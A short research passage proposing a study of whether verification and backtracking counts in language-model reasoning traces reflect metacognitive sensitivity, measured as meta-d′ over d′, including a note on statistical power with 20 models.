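No published study seems to have counted verification and backtracking and measured metacognitive sensitivity on the same traces. To test whether the counts measure self-knowledge, researchers could give a set of models the same two-option reasoning problems, label the checks in every trace and ask for confidence after every answer. If the counts do measure self-knowledge, models that check more should have a higher ratio of meta-d′ to d′, even after researchers control for trace length. The test would need many models, because with 20, the number in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 is only about 62%.
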